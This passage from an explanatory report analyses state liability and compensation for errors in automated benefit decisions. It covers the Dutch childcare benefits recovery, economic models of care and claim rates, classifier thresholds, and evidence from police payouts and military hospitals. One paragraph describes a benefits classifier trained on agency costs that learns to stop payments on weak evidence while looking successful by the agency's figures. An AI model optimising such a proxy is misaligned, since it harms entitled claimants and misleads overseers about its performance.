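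The government had expected only a few thousand victims. Its estimates rose sharply again when it tried to assess actual losses. Parents could take these to a committee, but it worked so slowly that Princess Laurentien set up a foundation, which calculates a sum from each parent's account of what happened. In a trial, families received an average of €128,000 on top of their other compensation, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit scandal compensation plan will go ahead*. In 2024 the minister responsible put the total bill at no more than €3.9 billion, while the broadcaster NOS had reported up to €14 billion. The minister was probably counting only the foundation's scheme, because 26,000 families at €128,000 each would cost €3.3 billion.

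By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had applied for compensation for further losses, and the government expected about 26,000. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament that July, state secretary Sandra Palmen estimated that the committee would have needed another ten to twenty years to clear its queue. The government therefore directed these parents to the foundation or to the online service MijnHerstel, which both use standard amounts. Parents whose losses exceed these amounts can ask for an individual calculation, but must then show that the benefit problems caused each loss and how large it was.

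Four in five parents prefer the foundation to the online route, although an offer takes about three months through the foundation and can take one month online, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The foundation was closing about 300 cases a month and needed to close at least 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027. People whom a tax office has ruined may understandably prefer to talk to a person rather than fill in the finance ministry's form.

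Courts imposed penalty payments for late decisions to speed up the government, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these no longer worked as an incentive. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) describes an October bill that would clarify deadlines and put parents abroad on the same terms as those at home.

The statute gives victims' children a payment of their own, but it did not end the lawsuits. Some children of one affected mother sued for more, and on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to them, according to Blik op nieuws in its report *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The judges found that the benefit rules protected only the mother, but that the state also owed the children a duty of care, because eight years of demands and deductions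 would foreseeably ruin a family that depended on her income. They called the case exceptional and have yet to set the damages. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put parliamentary questions about the ruling to the government the following week, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. If more children win such claims, the total cost of compensation could rise again.

### The 20,000 parents who may not have been victims

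In June 2026 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation for the benefits scandal without being victims of it. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises the findings, which rest on seven sources and on internal emails and memos. If the number is right, these parents make up almost half of everyone recognised as a victim.

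The dispute is over whether the authority wrote to parents before stopping their benefit. The government treated parents as victims of bias if the authority had not, since they then had no chance to respond. Many said they had received no letter, and the government chose to believe them. But the authority had records of the letters it had sent. According to NRC's sources, officials warned from the start that these records contradicted many parents' accounts, and the politicians in charge blocked their use. Government auditors confirmed in early 2026 that the records existed and found no reason to doubt their accuracy.

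Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the records show that the authority sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. A parent might also be a victim for another reason, such as a demand for far too many documents. The government had not recorded which parents qualified only because of a missing letter. The only way to find out would be to assess everyone again, which she refused to do because it would cause delay and distress, and the government had promised parents that they could keep the money.

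Palmen's first argument is sound. As the MiDAS letters in Michigan show, it can mean little that an agency posted a letter. But her argument weakens NRC's exact figure more than its main point, because the government chose not to check evidence that it had. The government does use the same records when parents object, appeal or sue, so a parent who contests a refusal may face a stricter test than one whose claim it accepted at once. Palmen could also have had a random sample of a few hundred files checked, which would have given a fair estimate of the errors without reopening every case.

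### What speed costs

The advantages of a flat payment depend on how unequal the losses are. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 people in the benefits example lost €500 each and the other 500 lost €4,500 each. The total is still €3 million. Suppose also that a proper assessment costs €600 per person.

| Method | Paid to victims | Cost of assessment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,500 for everyone | €3 million | None | 1,500 people get €1,000 too much, 500 get €3,000 too little |
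| Assessment for everyone | €3 million | €1.2 million | Everyone gets the right sum, slowly |
| A choice of €600 or assessment | €3.15 million | €300,000 | 1,500 people get €100 too much, 500 get the right sum |

Giving people a choice works well because they know roughly what they lost, and those with small losses will take the quick payment. The Robodebt payments are based on this idea. But offering a choice fails people who have large losses and no documents to prove them. If half of the 500 settled for €600 because they could prove nothing, each would receive €3,900 less than they lost.

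The Dutch scheme gave parents a flat €30,000 and let them apply for more. That was kinder, but anyone who might have lost more than that had good reason to apply, and each application made the queue longer.

The size of the flat sum also matters. Twenty thousand mistaken payments of €30,000 would cost at least €600 million, while the same number of Robodebt payments of $1,750 would cost $35 million. A government can afford to pay small sums on trust, but for large ones it needs a test it can apply quickly from its own records, as in Australia, where the government's data determine most claimants' categories. The Dutch test depended on each parent's story and on whether officials had been biased, which nobody can establish quickly.

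Checking too little can also cause delay later, because parents whom the Dutch government wrongly recognised may claim further losses and real victims then have to wait behind them. But a strict quick test can miss real victims, as the first check did with 14,740 parents. Wrongly refusing victims harms them a second time, so it was reasonable to prefer mistakes in the parents' favour, though 20,000 such mistakes were perhaps too many given what they cost.

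### A fund for harm that nobody can prevent

Both governments designed their schemes after the harm had happened. The Conseil d'État's 2022 study suggests compensation funds for AI systems that benefit the public but carry unavoidable risks. Such a fund would suit the 40 people whom a face-matching system locks out of their accounts. It could also pay people wrongly flagged whose losses are too small or too common to qualify under the principle of equality before public burdens.

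The fund could pay whenever a result turned out to be wrong, whether or not anyone was biased or careless. When an agency stopped a benefit and later restored it, its records would often be enough to identify the victims, and the fund could send them a small fixed sum without waiting for a claim. People with larger losses could ask for an assessment. It would be better if the fund were independent of the agency, since victims should not have to ask the agency that harmed them to put a value on their distress.

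The drawback of a no-fault fund is that it can compensate victims without anyone having to find out what went wrong. If a fund had promptly paid every Robodebt victim in 2019, the Royal Commission might have seemed unnecessary. The agency would also have less reason to prevent the next error if the money did not come from its own budget.

Some of this loss is avoidable. In the Dutch recovery, a case officer explains to each recognised parent what went wrong year by year and apologises on the government's behalf, and parents say in surveys that they value this contact. But these conversations take time, and no official has to admit to anything. A fund could go further if it had the power to recover what it pays from those liable. Since 2002, a French public office has compensated patients for serious medical accidents when nobody was at fault. When someone was at fault but the insurer refuses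 to pay, the office can compensate the patient and then seek the money from whoever is liable. A fund for automated decisions could do the same, provided it had access to the system's records and staff who could understand them.

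## How each regime changes what an agency spends on preventing errors

An agency that has to pay for its mistakes has a financial reason to make fewer of them. Economists have a standard model for comparing the strength of this incentive under different liability rules. They developed it for drivers, polluters and manufacturers, so it needs some changes to fit a public body.

### Care and activity

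The model separates an agency's level of care from its level of activity. The level of care is how much the agency spends on preventing errors, for example on testing, and the level of activity is how much it automates.

Let x be the level of care, c(x) its cost, p(x) the chance of harm, which falls as care rises, and h the size of the harm. Society wants the level of care that minimises

c(x) + p(x)h

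More testing is worthwhile as long as another euro spent on it prevents more than a euro of expected harm. The best level of testing is denoted x*. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) measures care in money, so his version of the formula for total expected cost is x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident causes.

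Under strict liability, the economists' name for liability without fault, the injurer pays for all the harm it causes. Its costs are the same as society's, so it chooses x*, the level of care that minimizes them. Under a fault rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires x*, the injurer again chooses x*, because more care would cost extra without reducing its liability, and less care would save it less than it would have to pay for the harm.

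Both rules therefore lead to the same level of care, but the fault rule is harder for a court to apply. Under strict liability a judge only has to measure the harm, while under a fault rule the judge must also work out how much care the agency should have taken and how much it took. Courts cannot observe some kinds of care, such as a programmer stopping to investigate an odd test result, and only strict liability gives the agency a reason to pay for them.

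Liability rules differ in how much they discourage the use of a risky system, a point first developed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980). Even with proper care, each use costs society c(x*) in precautions and p(x*)h in remaining expected harm. A strictly liable injurer pays both, so it uses the system only when the benefit covers both. A careful injurer under a fault rule pays only for the precautions, so it uses the system too much.

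### How many victims have to claim

The agency in the running example wrongly stops the benefits of 2,000 people a year and causes €3 million of harm. Suppose it could halve the errors by spending €1 million a year on better data and testing. It should do so, because the combined cost of harm and prevention would fall from €3 million to €2.5 million.

In the model, the injurer compensates every victim. In practice, the agency pays for only a share of the harm, the claim rate (q in the table). The table is based on the assumption that the fault rule correctly requires the improvement and excuses an agency that makes it.

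| Rule | Agency's cost without the improvement | Agency's cost with it | It improves the tool if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | €3 million × q | €1 million + €1.5 million × q | q is above 2/3 |
| Fault rule | €3 million × q | €1 million | q is above 1/3 |

The improvement ends the agency's liability under the fault rule but only halves it under strict liability, so fewer claims are enough to make the improvement worthwhile under the fault rule. Shavell argues more generally that damages under a fault rule can be somewhat lower than the harm and still produce the right level of care.

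This advantage depends on equally many people claiming under both rules. But carelessness is hard to prove, and if that difficulty makes half of the potential claimants give up or lose, the advantage disappears.

The lower threshold also depends on making a careless agency pay for all 2,000 errors, although a careful agency would still have made 1,000 of them. If a court compensates only the people whom the improvement would have spared, the agency's bill without the improvement falls to €1.5 million × q, and the threshold rises to two-thirds. Shavell prefers to count all the harm, mainly because courts often cannot tell the two groups apart. This may well be the case with a learned model, and the threshold then depends on how the court handles the uncertainty. If it awards everyone full compensation, the threshold stays at one-third. If it awards each person half, for a lost chance of 50%,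 the threshold rises to two-thirds. If it requires a probability above 50%, nobody receives compensation and the agency has no reason to make the improvement.

Actual claim rates may be far below either threshold. If one victim in 275 received compensation, as in HMRC's Child Benefit case, the agency would pay about €11,000 a year, too little to justify spending €1 million on prevention. The rate was much higher for Robodebt, but only about a third of victims registered. Even if everyone who registered received full compensation, the claim rate would be close to the lower threshold and well below the higher one.

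People rarely sue over small losses because suing is expensive. In Shavell's example, a victim loses 100 but would have to spend 200 to sue. The injurer could cut the chance of harm from certainty to 1% by spending 1, but has no reason to because nobody sues, and society loses 100. If victims did sue, the injurer would take care, and the expected total cost of care, harm and lawsuits would be 4. A victim deciding whether to sue has no reason to consider the harm her lawsuit might prevent for others.

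The textbook remedy is to divide damages by the share of harmed people who claim successfully, so that the agency pays as much in total as the harm it caused. At HMRC's rate of 1 in 275, someone who lost €1,500 would receive €412,500. French courts would refuse, since they never award more than the loss. It makes more sense to compensate a larger share of the people harmed, for instance by having the agency pay everyone whose benefit it later restores, without waiting for them to ask.

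Such payments can improve care without matching each victim's exact loss. Shavell points out that injurers rarely know in advance how much a particular victim will lose, so they take the same precautions whether courts measure each loss or use averages. An agency has as much reason to test its software if it expects to make 2,000 flat payments of €1,500 as if it expects 2,000 individually assessed awards totalling the same €3 million. But if the agency knows which people an error will hurt most, a flat sum gives it no extra reason to protect them.

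Court mistakes also distort agencies' spending more under the fault rule. If agencies know that judges will accept less than the right level of care, they will provide only that lower level. A requirement of gross fault has this effect by design. If the court is unpredictable, agencies may spend too much. Suppose the agency has made the improvement, every victim sues, and there is still a 30% chance that a judge will wrongly find the agency careless. Extra paperwork costing €300,000 would cut that chance to 5%. This would save the agency €375,000 in expected damages on the remaining €1.5 million of harm, so the agency would gain from the paperwork even if it prevented no errors.

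### Automating when it isn't worth it

Suppose the improved tool saves the agency €1.2 million a year in staff costs, after paying for the improvement, and the caseworkers it replaces made none of these errors. Under the fault rule, the agency has done everything the court requires, so the remaining €1.5 million of harm falls on citizens. The agency gains €1.2 million by automating, while society as a whole loses €300,000. If the agency were strictly liable and every victim claimed, it would owe the €1.5 million itself, so it would keep its caseworkers.

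Claim rates matter here too. Without the improvement, automation would save the agency €2.2 million before any compensation, but society would lose €800,000. The next table shows what an agency would do if it considered only its own costs, again assuming that a careless agency pays for all its errors.

| Claim rate | Strictly liable agency | Agency under the fault rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Automates without the improvement: society loses €800,000 | The same |
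| 1/3 to 2/3 | Automates without the improvement: society loses €800,000 | Automates with it: society loses €300,000 |
| 2/3 to 80% | Automates with the improvement: society loses €300,000 | The same |
| Above 80% | Keeps its caseworkers: no loss | Automates with the improvement: society loses €300,000 |

Strict liability therefore gives a better result than a fault rule only when more than four in five victims get paid. A country that adopts strict liability without making claims easy may end up with worse software than under a fault rule.

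The assumption that caseworkers make none of these errors is generous. If they cause €500,000 of harm a year, replacing them with the improved tool leaves society €200,000 better off. But an agency that is strictly liable for software and pays nothing for careful caseworkers' errors would still keep the caseworkers, because the €1.5 million it would owe in compensation exceeds the €1.2 million it would save. This is a good economic argument for the Conseil d'État's technological neutrality. The same liability rule should cover people and software, or agencies will choose between them based partly on whose errors they must compensate.

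American courts impose strict liability only on activities that are both very dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) calls the second condition a serious mistake because it excludes common activities that cause a lot of harm. The French requirement of special damage has a similar effect on automated decisions. An agency has to count the losses of the 40 people whom its face-matching system locks out, but it can ignore a lawful error that does moderate harm to thousands. The level of activity matters most when much harm remains despite proper care, so the French rule excludes some of the cases where strict liability would be most useful.

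### Unlawful decisions and lawful ones

Although French service fault is a fault regime, it works like strict liability for unlawful refusals, because every unlawful refusal is a fault, however carefully the agency tested its tool. The agency pays for the errors that remain after the improvement, which gives it a reason not to automate too much. But the improvement is worth its cost to the agency only if the claim rate is above two-thirds.

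For lawful decisions, by contrast, the baker whose shop a rescue fund passed over must prove that the agency was careless, so an agency that trains its model properly can rank any number of firms without paying for wrong predictions. An innocent parent whom a tool selects for a check usually gets no compensation either. Before automation, the cost of caseworkers limited how many checks an agency could run. Software that picks the names, sends the questionnaires and reads the answers removes most of that limit, but each parent still loses several days collecting documents.

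If wrongful refusals become expensive, an agency may avoid refusing applicants by asking for more documents or taking longer to decide, and wait for them to give up. Unless courts also treat long delays as faults, some applicants would be harmed by delay instead of refusal.

In England, a benefit claimant can rarely sue the agency for negligence, so the rate of such claims is close to zero. Any pressure on the agency to improve its software has to come from appeals, auditors, ministers or its own staff.

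### Votes and budgets

The analysis so far assumes that an agency, like a company, wants to keep its costs down. Levinson (2000) argues in *Making Government Pay* that this assumption is wrong, because governments respond to political incentives rather than market ones. A company's owners lose money when it pays damages and may replace its managers, whereas taxpayers fund an agency's damages and its officials lose no money of their own. Paying damages changes what officials do only if it loses them votes or uses money they wanted to spend on something else. A single €1,500 claim that makes the evening news may therefore influence them more than a €3 million bill that nobody notices.

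*State Liability*, an economic analysis by De Mot and Faure, discusses a related doubt raised by the legal scholar Hans-Bernd Schäfer. He argues that politicians want to be re-elected, and that compensation often falls due after they have left office. The cases in earlier sections partly support him. Michigan started using MiDAS in 2013 and announced the settlement in 2022. Australia's Liberal-led government started Robodebt and agreed to the first settlement while still in office, but the much larger second one came under a Labor government.

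De Mot and Faure think Schäfer goes too far. They argue that somebody's budget has to cover the damages, and that officials whom voters press for better services and lower taxes have reason to avoid wasting money. Career officials also stay longer than ministers and, according to a common theory of bureaucracy, want bigger budgets, so they dislike anything that reduces them. Elections can't replace liability, because voters know little about most official errors, and the victims may be poor people with little political influence, as people on benefits often are. But De Mot and Faure concede that they have no data to show that liability deters public bodies. The next section covers the evidence collected since.

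If agencies respond to costs that fall on their own budgets, it matters a great deal which budget pays compensation. A director who must find €3 million in her own department will ask what went wrong with the tool, whereas she may never see the figure if a central fund pays. But charging the department takes money from services for other claimants, so there is a case for having a central fund pay the victims at once and charging the department over several years.

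The prospect of one large judgment may, by contrast, deter small authorities too much. Serkin (2006) makes this argument about American local governments that have to compensate property owners for regulations. He considers them risk averse and proposes reducing what they owe. The argument could also apply to a town of 3,000 people considering a chatbot. Insurance seems a better answer than lower compensation, at least if the insurer can check how the town tests its software and set the premium accordingly.

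### Where the agency draws the line

A benefits agency makes two kinds of error, which affect its budget very differently. It loses money when it pays someone who is not entitled, but it may lose nothing when it refuses someone who is entitled, unless that person appeals or sues.

This affects the threshold of a classifier, a program that gives each claimant a probability of being ineligible. Someone has to choose the score at which the agency acts. Suppose that paying an ineligible person costs €500 before anyone notices, and that wrongly stopping an eligible person's benefit causes her a loss of €1,500, even if the agency later restores it. With a probability s that the claimant is ineligible, stopping the payment reduces total losses only if

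s × €500 > (1 − s) × €1,500

which means that s must be above 75%. Even this is generous to the agency, because an economist would point out that the ineligible person does at least get the €500.

An agency that looks only at its own budget replaces the €1,500 with what it expects to pay. The lower the claim rate, the lower the score at which it stops people's payments.

| Claim rate | Expected payment for each wrongful stop | Score at which stopping pays for the agency |
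|---|---|---|
| 100% | €1,500 | 75% |
| 1/3 | €500 | 50% |
| 10% | €150 | 23% |
| 1 in 275 | About €5 | 1% |

If an agency stopped all payments to 1,000 claimants who each had a 30% chance of being ineligible, it would catch about 300 ineligible people and save €150,000, but it would cost the other 700 a total of €1.05 million. If 10% of those 700 people claim compensation, the agency pays €105,000 and has a net gain of €45,000.

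This result can occur without anyone intending it. When developers train a classifier, they can weight each kind of error by its cost. If they take those costs from the agency's accounts, the model will learn to stop payments on very weak evidence and will appear successful by the agency's own figures. This is misaligned behaviour in the sense used throughout, since the system minimises the agency's costs instead of determining who is entitled to payment.

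The law does not normally let an agency stop a benefit because someone is 76% likely to be ineligible. The calculation is more realistic where a statute permits suspension on suspicion, or where the score only determines whom to check. The problem is even worse for checks, because the agency normally owes nothing to the innocent people it checks and has only its own staff costs to consider.

An agency may also profit from its errors. If it restores benefits only to people who complain, it keeps the money it owes everyone else. Michigan's unemployment agency also charged heavy penalties, and its operating fund grew while it used MiDAS. Compensation has to exceed such gains before it gives an agency a financial reason to prevent errors, so it would be sensible to stop agencies from keeping the penalties they impose.

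Liability can also push the threshold too high. If a town decides who gets a benefit that the national government funds, and must compensate people it wrongly refuses, its cheapest policy is to approve everyone, because wrongful payments cost it nothing. De Mot and Faure report a broader version of this argument by the economist Gerrit De Geest. Public bodies have to balance many benefits and costs that fall on other people, and making them pay for only one of those costs may distort the balance. De Geest concludes that they should have more discretion and less liability than private actors. His argument is convincing for a police force deciding where to patrol, but much less so for a benefits agency whose own budget already bears the cost of wrongful payments, because liability for wrongful refusals makes it bear the cost of both errors.

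### When it makes sense for the state to pay

In their 2010 article *State Liability*, Dari-Mattiacci, Garoupa and Gomez-Pomar identify three possible purposes for making the state pay: to make officials take more care, to keep private people from reacting badly to official wrongs, and to tell the higher levels of government what the lower levels are doing. They do not think any of these justifies liability by itself.

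Liability makes officials more careful only if the incentive reaches whoever in the chain of command can prevent the harm. It may not, because public bodies often promote people by seniority and cannot easily cut anyone's pay. If it doesn't, the state keeps making the same mistakes and paying for them. Money then runs short, and the government may cut some other activity rather than the harmful one.

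Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues add that accidents may even increase, because a driver who knows that the state will pay for pothole damage may drive less carefully. They would therefore refuse compensation to careless victims. Levinson likewise notes that arguments based on the incentives of private actors often support withholding compensation.

The worry that compensation will make citizens careless seems minor for benefits. Few people will neglect their paperwork because they might be compensated after months without money, and victims often can't prevent the error. A defence based on the victim's carelessness could also do harm. Michigan's agency would have argued that people who did not answer its questionnaire were careless, when many of them had never received it.

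Automation may make it easier for an incentive to prevent errors to pass down the chain of command. To reduce errors by 10,000 caseworkers, an agency has to influence all of them, whereas a few people decide how a program works and how much to spend on testing it. The incentive has to reach fewer people, but it still has to reach the right ones. HMRC's senior managers could hardly have weighed the cost of dropping the upfront payroll check, because nobody had asked them.

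The second purpose of compensation is to give people a reason to stay honest when they are treated unjustly. If a corrupt official refuses an honest entrepreneur a permit, the entrepreneur may decide to pay the bribe, but is less likely to if he can get compensation. Similarly, punishing innocent people makes obeying the law less attractive. If an automated program treats careful claimants as fraudsters, reporting every euro of income gives them little protection, and some may stop doing it. Compensation restores part of the advantage of being honest, whether or not it makes any official more careful.

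A series of successful claims can show a ministry that an agency's tool is faulty. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues consider this a very expensive way to find out, like waiting for the Chernobyl reactor to explode to learn whether its managers were competent. An agency could instead recheck a random sample of its decisions each month. Politicians tend to settle embarrassing cases early and generously, because taxpayers pay and the politicians avoid the publicity. In Australia, most of what officials had known came out through the Royal Commission rather than the class action.

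Liability can even reduce the information available about errors, because an agency that pays for every error it discovers has a reason not to look for them. This weakens any scheme that relies on the agency's own records, so someone else, such as an auditor, should draw the sample of decisions to check.

Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues argue that liability works best on agencies with a clear hierarchy that responds to costs. They note the awkward consequence that the better an agency is run, the more liability it should face.

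### Making the official pay

If an agency's liability does not give its officials a reason to take care, the law could impose liability directly on the official in charge. In the model, an injurer whose assets, y, are smaller than the harm, h, can lose at most y. He therefore minimises c(x) + p(x)y instead of c(x) + p(x)h, and takes too little care.

But that assumes the official pays for the care himself. He contributes some of his own time and effort, while the agency pays for tests, consultants and extra staff. Personal liability may therefore make him spend too much of the agency's money. Suppose he has €200,000 and thinks there is a 2% chance that a court will make him pay all of it for harm caused by a new tool. More tests would cost the agency €500,000, prevent €50,000 of harm and cut his risk to 1%. The tests are a bad investment for society, but they reduce his expected loss by €2,000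 and cost him nothing, so he will ask for them.

The official may also refuse to approve the tool. The improved tool that replaces error-prone caseworkers leaves society €200,000 better off every year, but he gets none of that and bears an expected loss of €4,000. *Defensive Administration*, by Battini and Decarolis, is named after this kind of behaviour, in which officials avoid useful decisions, or do nothing, because they fear a personal loss. In theory the state could pay officials more for taking the risk. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues doubt that it would, because politicians would take the blame for the higher salaries. They also expect good candidates to avoid jobs that carry this risk.

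De Mot and Faure (2014), in *Public Authority Liability and the Chilling Effect*, find that studies disagree about whether liability makes public authorities over-cautious. Their model suggests that the effect depends largely on how often courts blame the wrong person. Liability for misfeasance or French personal fault generally excludes honest mistakes, so it should cause little over-caution, but it also gives officials little reason to test a lawful tool more thoroughly.

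Over-caution is also less of a danger when the law leaves no choice. De Mot and Faure (2016), in *Discretion and the Economics of Defensive Behaviour by Public Bodies*, compare the rules in England, France and Germany. They find that public bodies mainly have immunity where the right decision is very uncertain, and often lack it where the law specifies what to do. This pattern fits the economics of defensive behaviour fairly well in France and Germany, and less well in England. A child-protection officer who fears a lawsuit may remove a child from a family that could have coped. An agency that must pay a benefit to everyone who meets five written conditions has no such defensive option, as long as wrongful refusals and delays also cost it money, because it can avoid paying compensation only by making the right decision.

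## What evidence shows about payouts and government behaviour

Nobody appears to have compared how different liability regimes affect agencies that automate their decisions. Such a study would need agencies that use similar software under different liability rules, and reliable figures for how often each is wrong. Few governments publish a full list of their automated systems, and an agency that never rechecks a sample of its decisions doesn't know its error rate. The most useful evidence comes from American police departments and military hospitals.

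Compensation prevents errors only if the cost reaches the unit that made them, the people there respond, and their response improves their work. Findings on whether the cost reaches the unit should apply fairly well to software, because a city's budget rules hardly depend on whether an officer or a program caused the harm. Findings about behaviour apply less well, because officers and doctors decide one case at a time, often under pressure, while a few people design a program that then decides thousands. These studies mostly test whether liability matters at all, so they can't show whether a fault rule works better than a no-fault rule.

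### Whose budget pays for police misconduct

People in the United States can sue police officers personally for violating their constitutional rights, but the officers hardly ever pay. Schwartz (2016) reports in *How Governments Pay* that plaintiffs won more than $735 million over six years in civil rights cases involving 81 law enforcement agencies. The officers paid 0.02% of that, about $150,000 in total, and their public employers paid the rest.

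Schwartz then investigated which part of government pays. She sent records requests to 140 cities, counties and states, and learned how 100 of them pay for police lawsuits. Half of the 100 police agencies already contributed some of the money, although most commentators had assumed that it came from general funds, and some had suggested charging it to the police instead. But many of the agencies that contributed were no worse off financially, because someone else covered any overspending.

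| Agency | Yearly allowance for lawsuits | Average yearly cost | Who covered the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Police Department | $16.5 million | Over $52 million | The city |
| Boston Police Department | $1.3 million | About three times as much | The city |
| Columbus Police Department | $225,000 | Over $475,000 | The city, unless the police had money to spare |
| Illinois State Police | $50,000 | About $3 million | The agency |

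A spokesman told Schwartz that lawsuits did not force Chicago's police to cut overtime or equipment. A former city attorney recalled that higher police payouts left less money to screen poor children for lead poisoning. The Illinois State Police, by contrast, paid for lawsuits with money it had set aside for cars and computers, and the Minnesota State Patrol delayed hiring and buying equipment.

Other places charge each department a premium based on its past claims. Raleigh, Tucson and Seattle increase the police budget to match any rise in the premium, so the rise gives the department no financial incentive to reduce claims. Schwartz concludes that payouts had no financial effect on at least 60% of the 62 largest agencies.

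In Schwartz's sample, payouts had a real effect when the agency paid from its own budget, got no extra money if it overspent, and could use any savings for something else. An agency that has to hand back whatever it doesn't spend on compensation doesn't benefit financially from making fewer mistakes. A government that wants a benefits agency to bear the cost of its errors therefore has to do more than put compensation in the agency's accounts.

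Charging a claim to a division may provide useful information even if it has no financial effect. The budget director in Memphis said the city charges claims to the responsible division partly to show what that division is costing. In Los Angeles County, the sheriff's department must also submit a plan for preventing similar incidents whenever a settlement exceeds $20,000. Most benefit claims are far smaller, so a similar rule for software should depend on the total cost of one type of error.

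### Whether the police behaved differently

Schwartz could not measure whether agencies that bore the cost of payouts treated people better. Police forces differ in size, funding and local crime, and many keep poor records of complaints and the use of force. A force may also record more complaints because it makes complaining easier. Similarly, a benefits agency that gave people a simple way to report mistakes might record more of them.

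Comparing one agency before and after a change in the rules would avoid some of these problems. In 2000, Washington, D.C. began making its agencies pay settlements below $10,000, to encourage them to manage risk. But the Justice Department was investigating the city's police at the time, and a year later the police entered a court-supervised reform agreement. Any improvement in policing could have come from the payment rule or from the investigation and agreement.

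Schwartz asked officials in six places where payouts affected the police budget about the arrangement. Five worked where the agency pays settlements directly. Two of them said this made their agencies try to prevent claims, while the other three said they would train and supervise officers well anyway. The sixth, a risk manager in Albuquerque, liked charging the police because it made them aware of what claims cost and created political pressure, but he thought other methods could do the same. None of the six considered the arrangement harmful.

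This evidence is thin because few officials would admit to a researcher that they manage risk badly or cut services to pay for lawsuits. The agencies' own records are more sobering. Albuquerque's police paid an average of 6.66% of their budget into the city's risk fund, far more than most, and the Los Angeles sheriff's department had to cover overruns of millions of dollars a year. Both still faced serious allegations of abuse. Financial pressure alone isn't enough, although these agencies might have been worse without it.

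### When an insurer makes the demands

Large cities usually pay claims themselves, sometimes with insurance against very large ones. Smaller places mostly buy commercial insurance or join a risk pool, in which public bodies insure one another. About 30% of mid-sized cities buy commercial insurance, according to the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars.

Insurance could easily make the police less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), in which the legal scholar John Rappaport summarises his interviews and other qualitative research on the industry, notes that many policies cover even assault and punitive damages. But insurers also have money at stake, so they try to prevent losses, and this can make them private regulators of the police.

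Schwartz found that insurers can be very effective at getting public bodies in small places to change. After a spike in claims, an insurer may demand new policies or the removal of particular staff as a condition of cover. At least some towns comply, and some police departments that did not comply lost their insurance and closed. This is the clearest evidence in her study that liability changes what a public body does, because both the demand and the response are specific. It is weaker evidence that fewer people get hurt, because showing that would require data on how officers behaved afterwards.

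Going without insurance can be expensive for a small town. Inkster, Michigan, which has about 25,000 residents, was insured only for claims above $2 million, so it raised property taxes by an average of $178 per household to pay a $1.37 million settlement over its police.

An insurer might be just as useful to a town that buys software for assessing benefit claims. It could, for instance, refuse to cover a tool that stops payments without a human check. But an insurer only has a financial reason to prevent errors that lead to compensation claims. If one victim in 275 receives compensation, as in HMRC's Child Benefit case, the insurer has almost nothing to lose and no reason to inspect the software. National agencies run the largest systems, and they generally have no outside insurer to make demands of them.

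### Patients who could not sue

Research on American military hospitals offers a much better test of whether the threat of being sued changes behaviour. During the study period, active-duty soldiers could not sue over negligent treatment by a military doctor on a base, but their families and retired personnel could. Anyone treated at a civilian hospital under contract with the military could also sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate how much care patients receive only because they might sue.

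Military hospitals may be cheaper for reasons unrelated to the right to sue, so comparing only soldiers treated on and off base would be misleading. Suppose treating a soldier costs $9,000 on base, where soldiers cannot sue, and $10,000 elsewhere. If treating family members, who can sue in both places, costs $500 less on base, then $500 of the soldiers' $1,000 gap comes from the hospitals themselves. The remaining $500, or 5% of the off-base cost, is the effect of not being able to sue.

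Frakes and Gruber's real estimate was also about 5%, based on hospital inpatients among nearly 12 million people the military health system covered from 2003 to 2013. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower among patients who could not sue, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from NBER, the economics institute that circulated the paper. The researchers found a similar result for total care in places where a base hospital closed and soldiers gained the ability to sue.

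The study of American military patients found no evidence that those who could not sue did worse, judging by deaths, readmissions and other measures, though it does not present this finding as conclusive. Liability therefore changed behaviour, but much of the additional care given to patients who could sue may have been wasted. Soldiers are healthier than most patients, and military doctors are more likely than other American doctors to be on a salary. The difference in pay makes the study more useful here, since officials are also salaried and earn nothing extra by being cautious.

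The result for childbirth was the opposite. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* uses the same military rules and compares births by the same mother. Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that doctors performed more caesareans and treated mothers more intensively when the doctors could not be sued. Fear of lawsuits can therefore reduce treatment as well as increase it, perhaps depending on which choice seems easier to defend.

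### What people call defensive

Doctors report far more defensive behaviour than a 5% difference in care might suggest. In *Comparison of accusations against physicians and the practice of defensive medicine*, a 2026 survey of 210 physicians, about 95% said they did at least one extra thing to protect themselves legally. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, another 2026 survey, found that defensive behaviour was very common among emergency physicians in Türkiye. It cites an estimate by Zheng and colleagues that about three-quarters of doctors worldwide practise defensively in some form.

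These findings don't contradict Frakes and Gruber, because almost every doctor could order an occasional unnecessary test without adding much to total spending. The surveys also count behaviour that patients would welcome. Among the 210 physicians, 44% ordered extra tests for legal protection, but 89% explained procedures in more detail and many kept better records. If fear of liability made a benefits agency explain its decisions and keep its logs, few people would consider that a harm.

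Doctors may also fear blame more than the cost of being sued. In *The practice of defensive medicine among hospital doctors in the United Kingdom*, a survey of 204 doctors, 90% had some form of indemnity cover and only 14% had ever been sued, yet 86% did not believe they worked in a blame-free culture. Covering an official's legal costs may therefore do less to prevent excessive caution than courts and legislatures expect.

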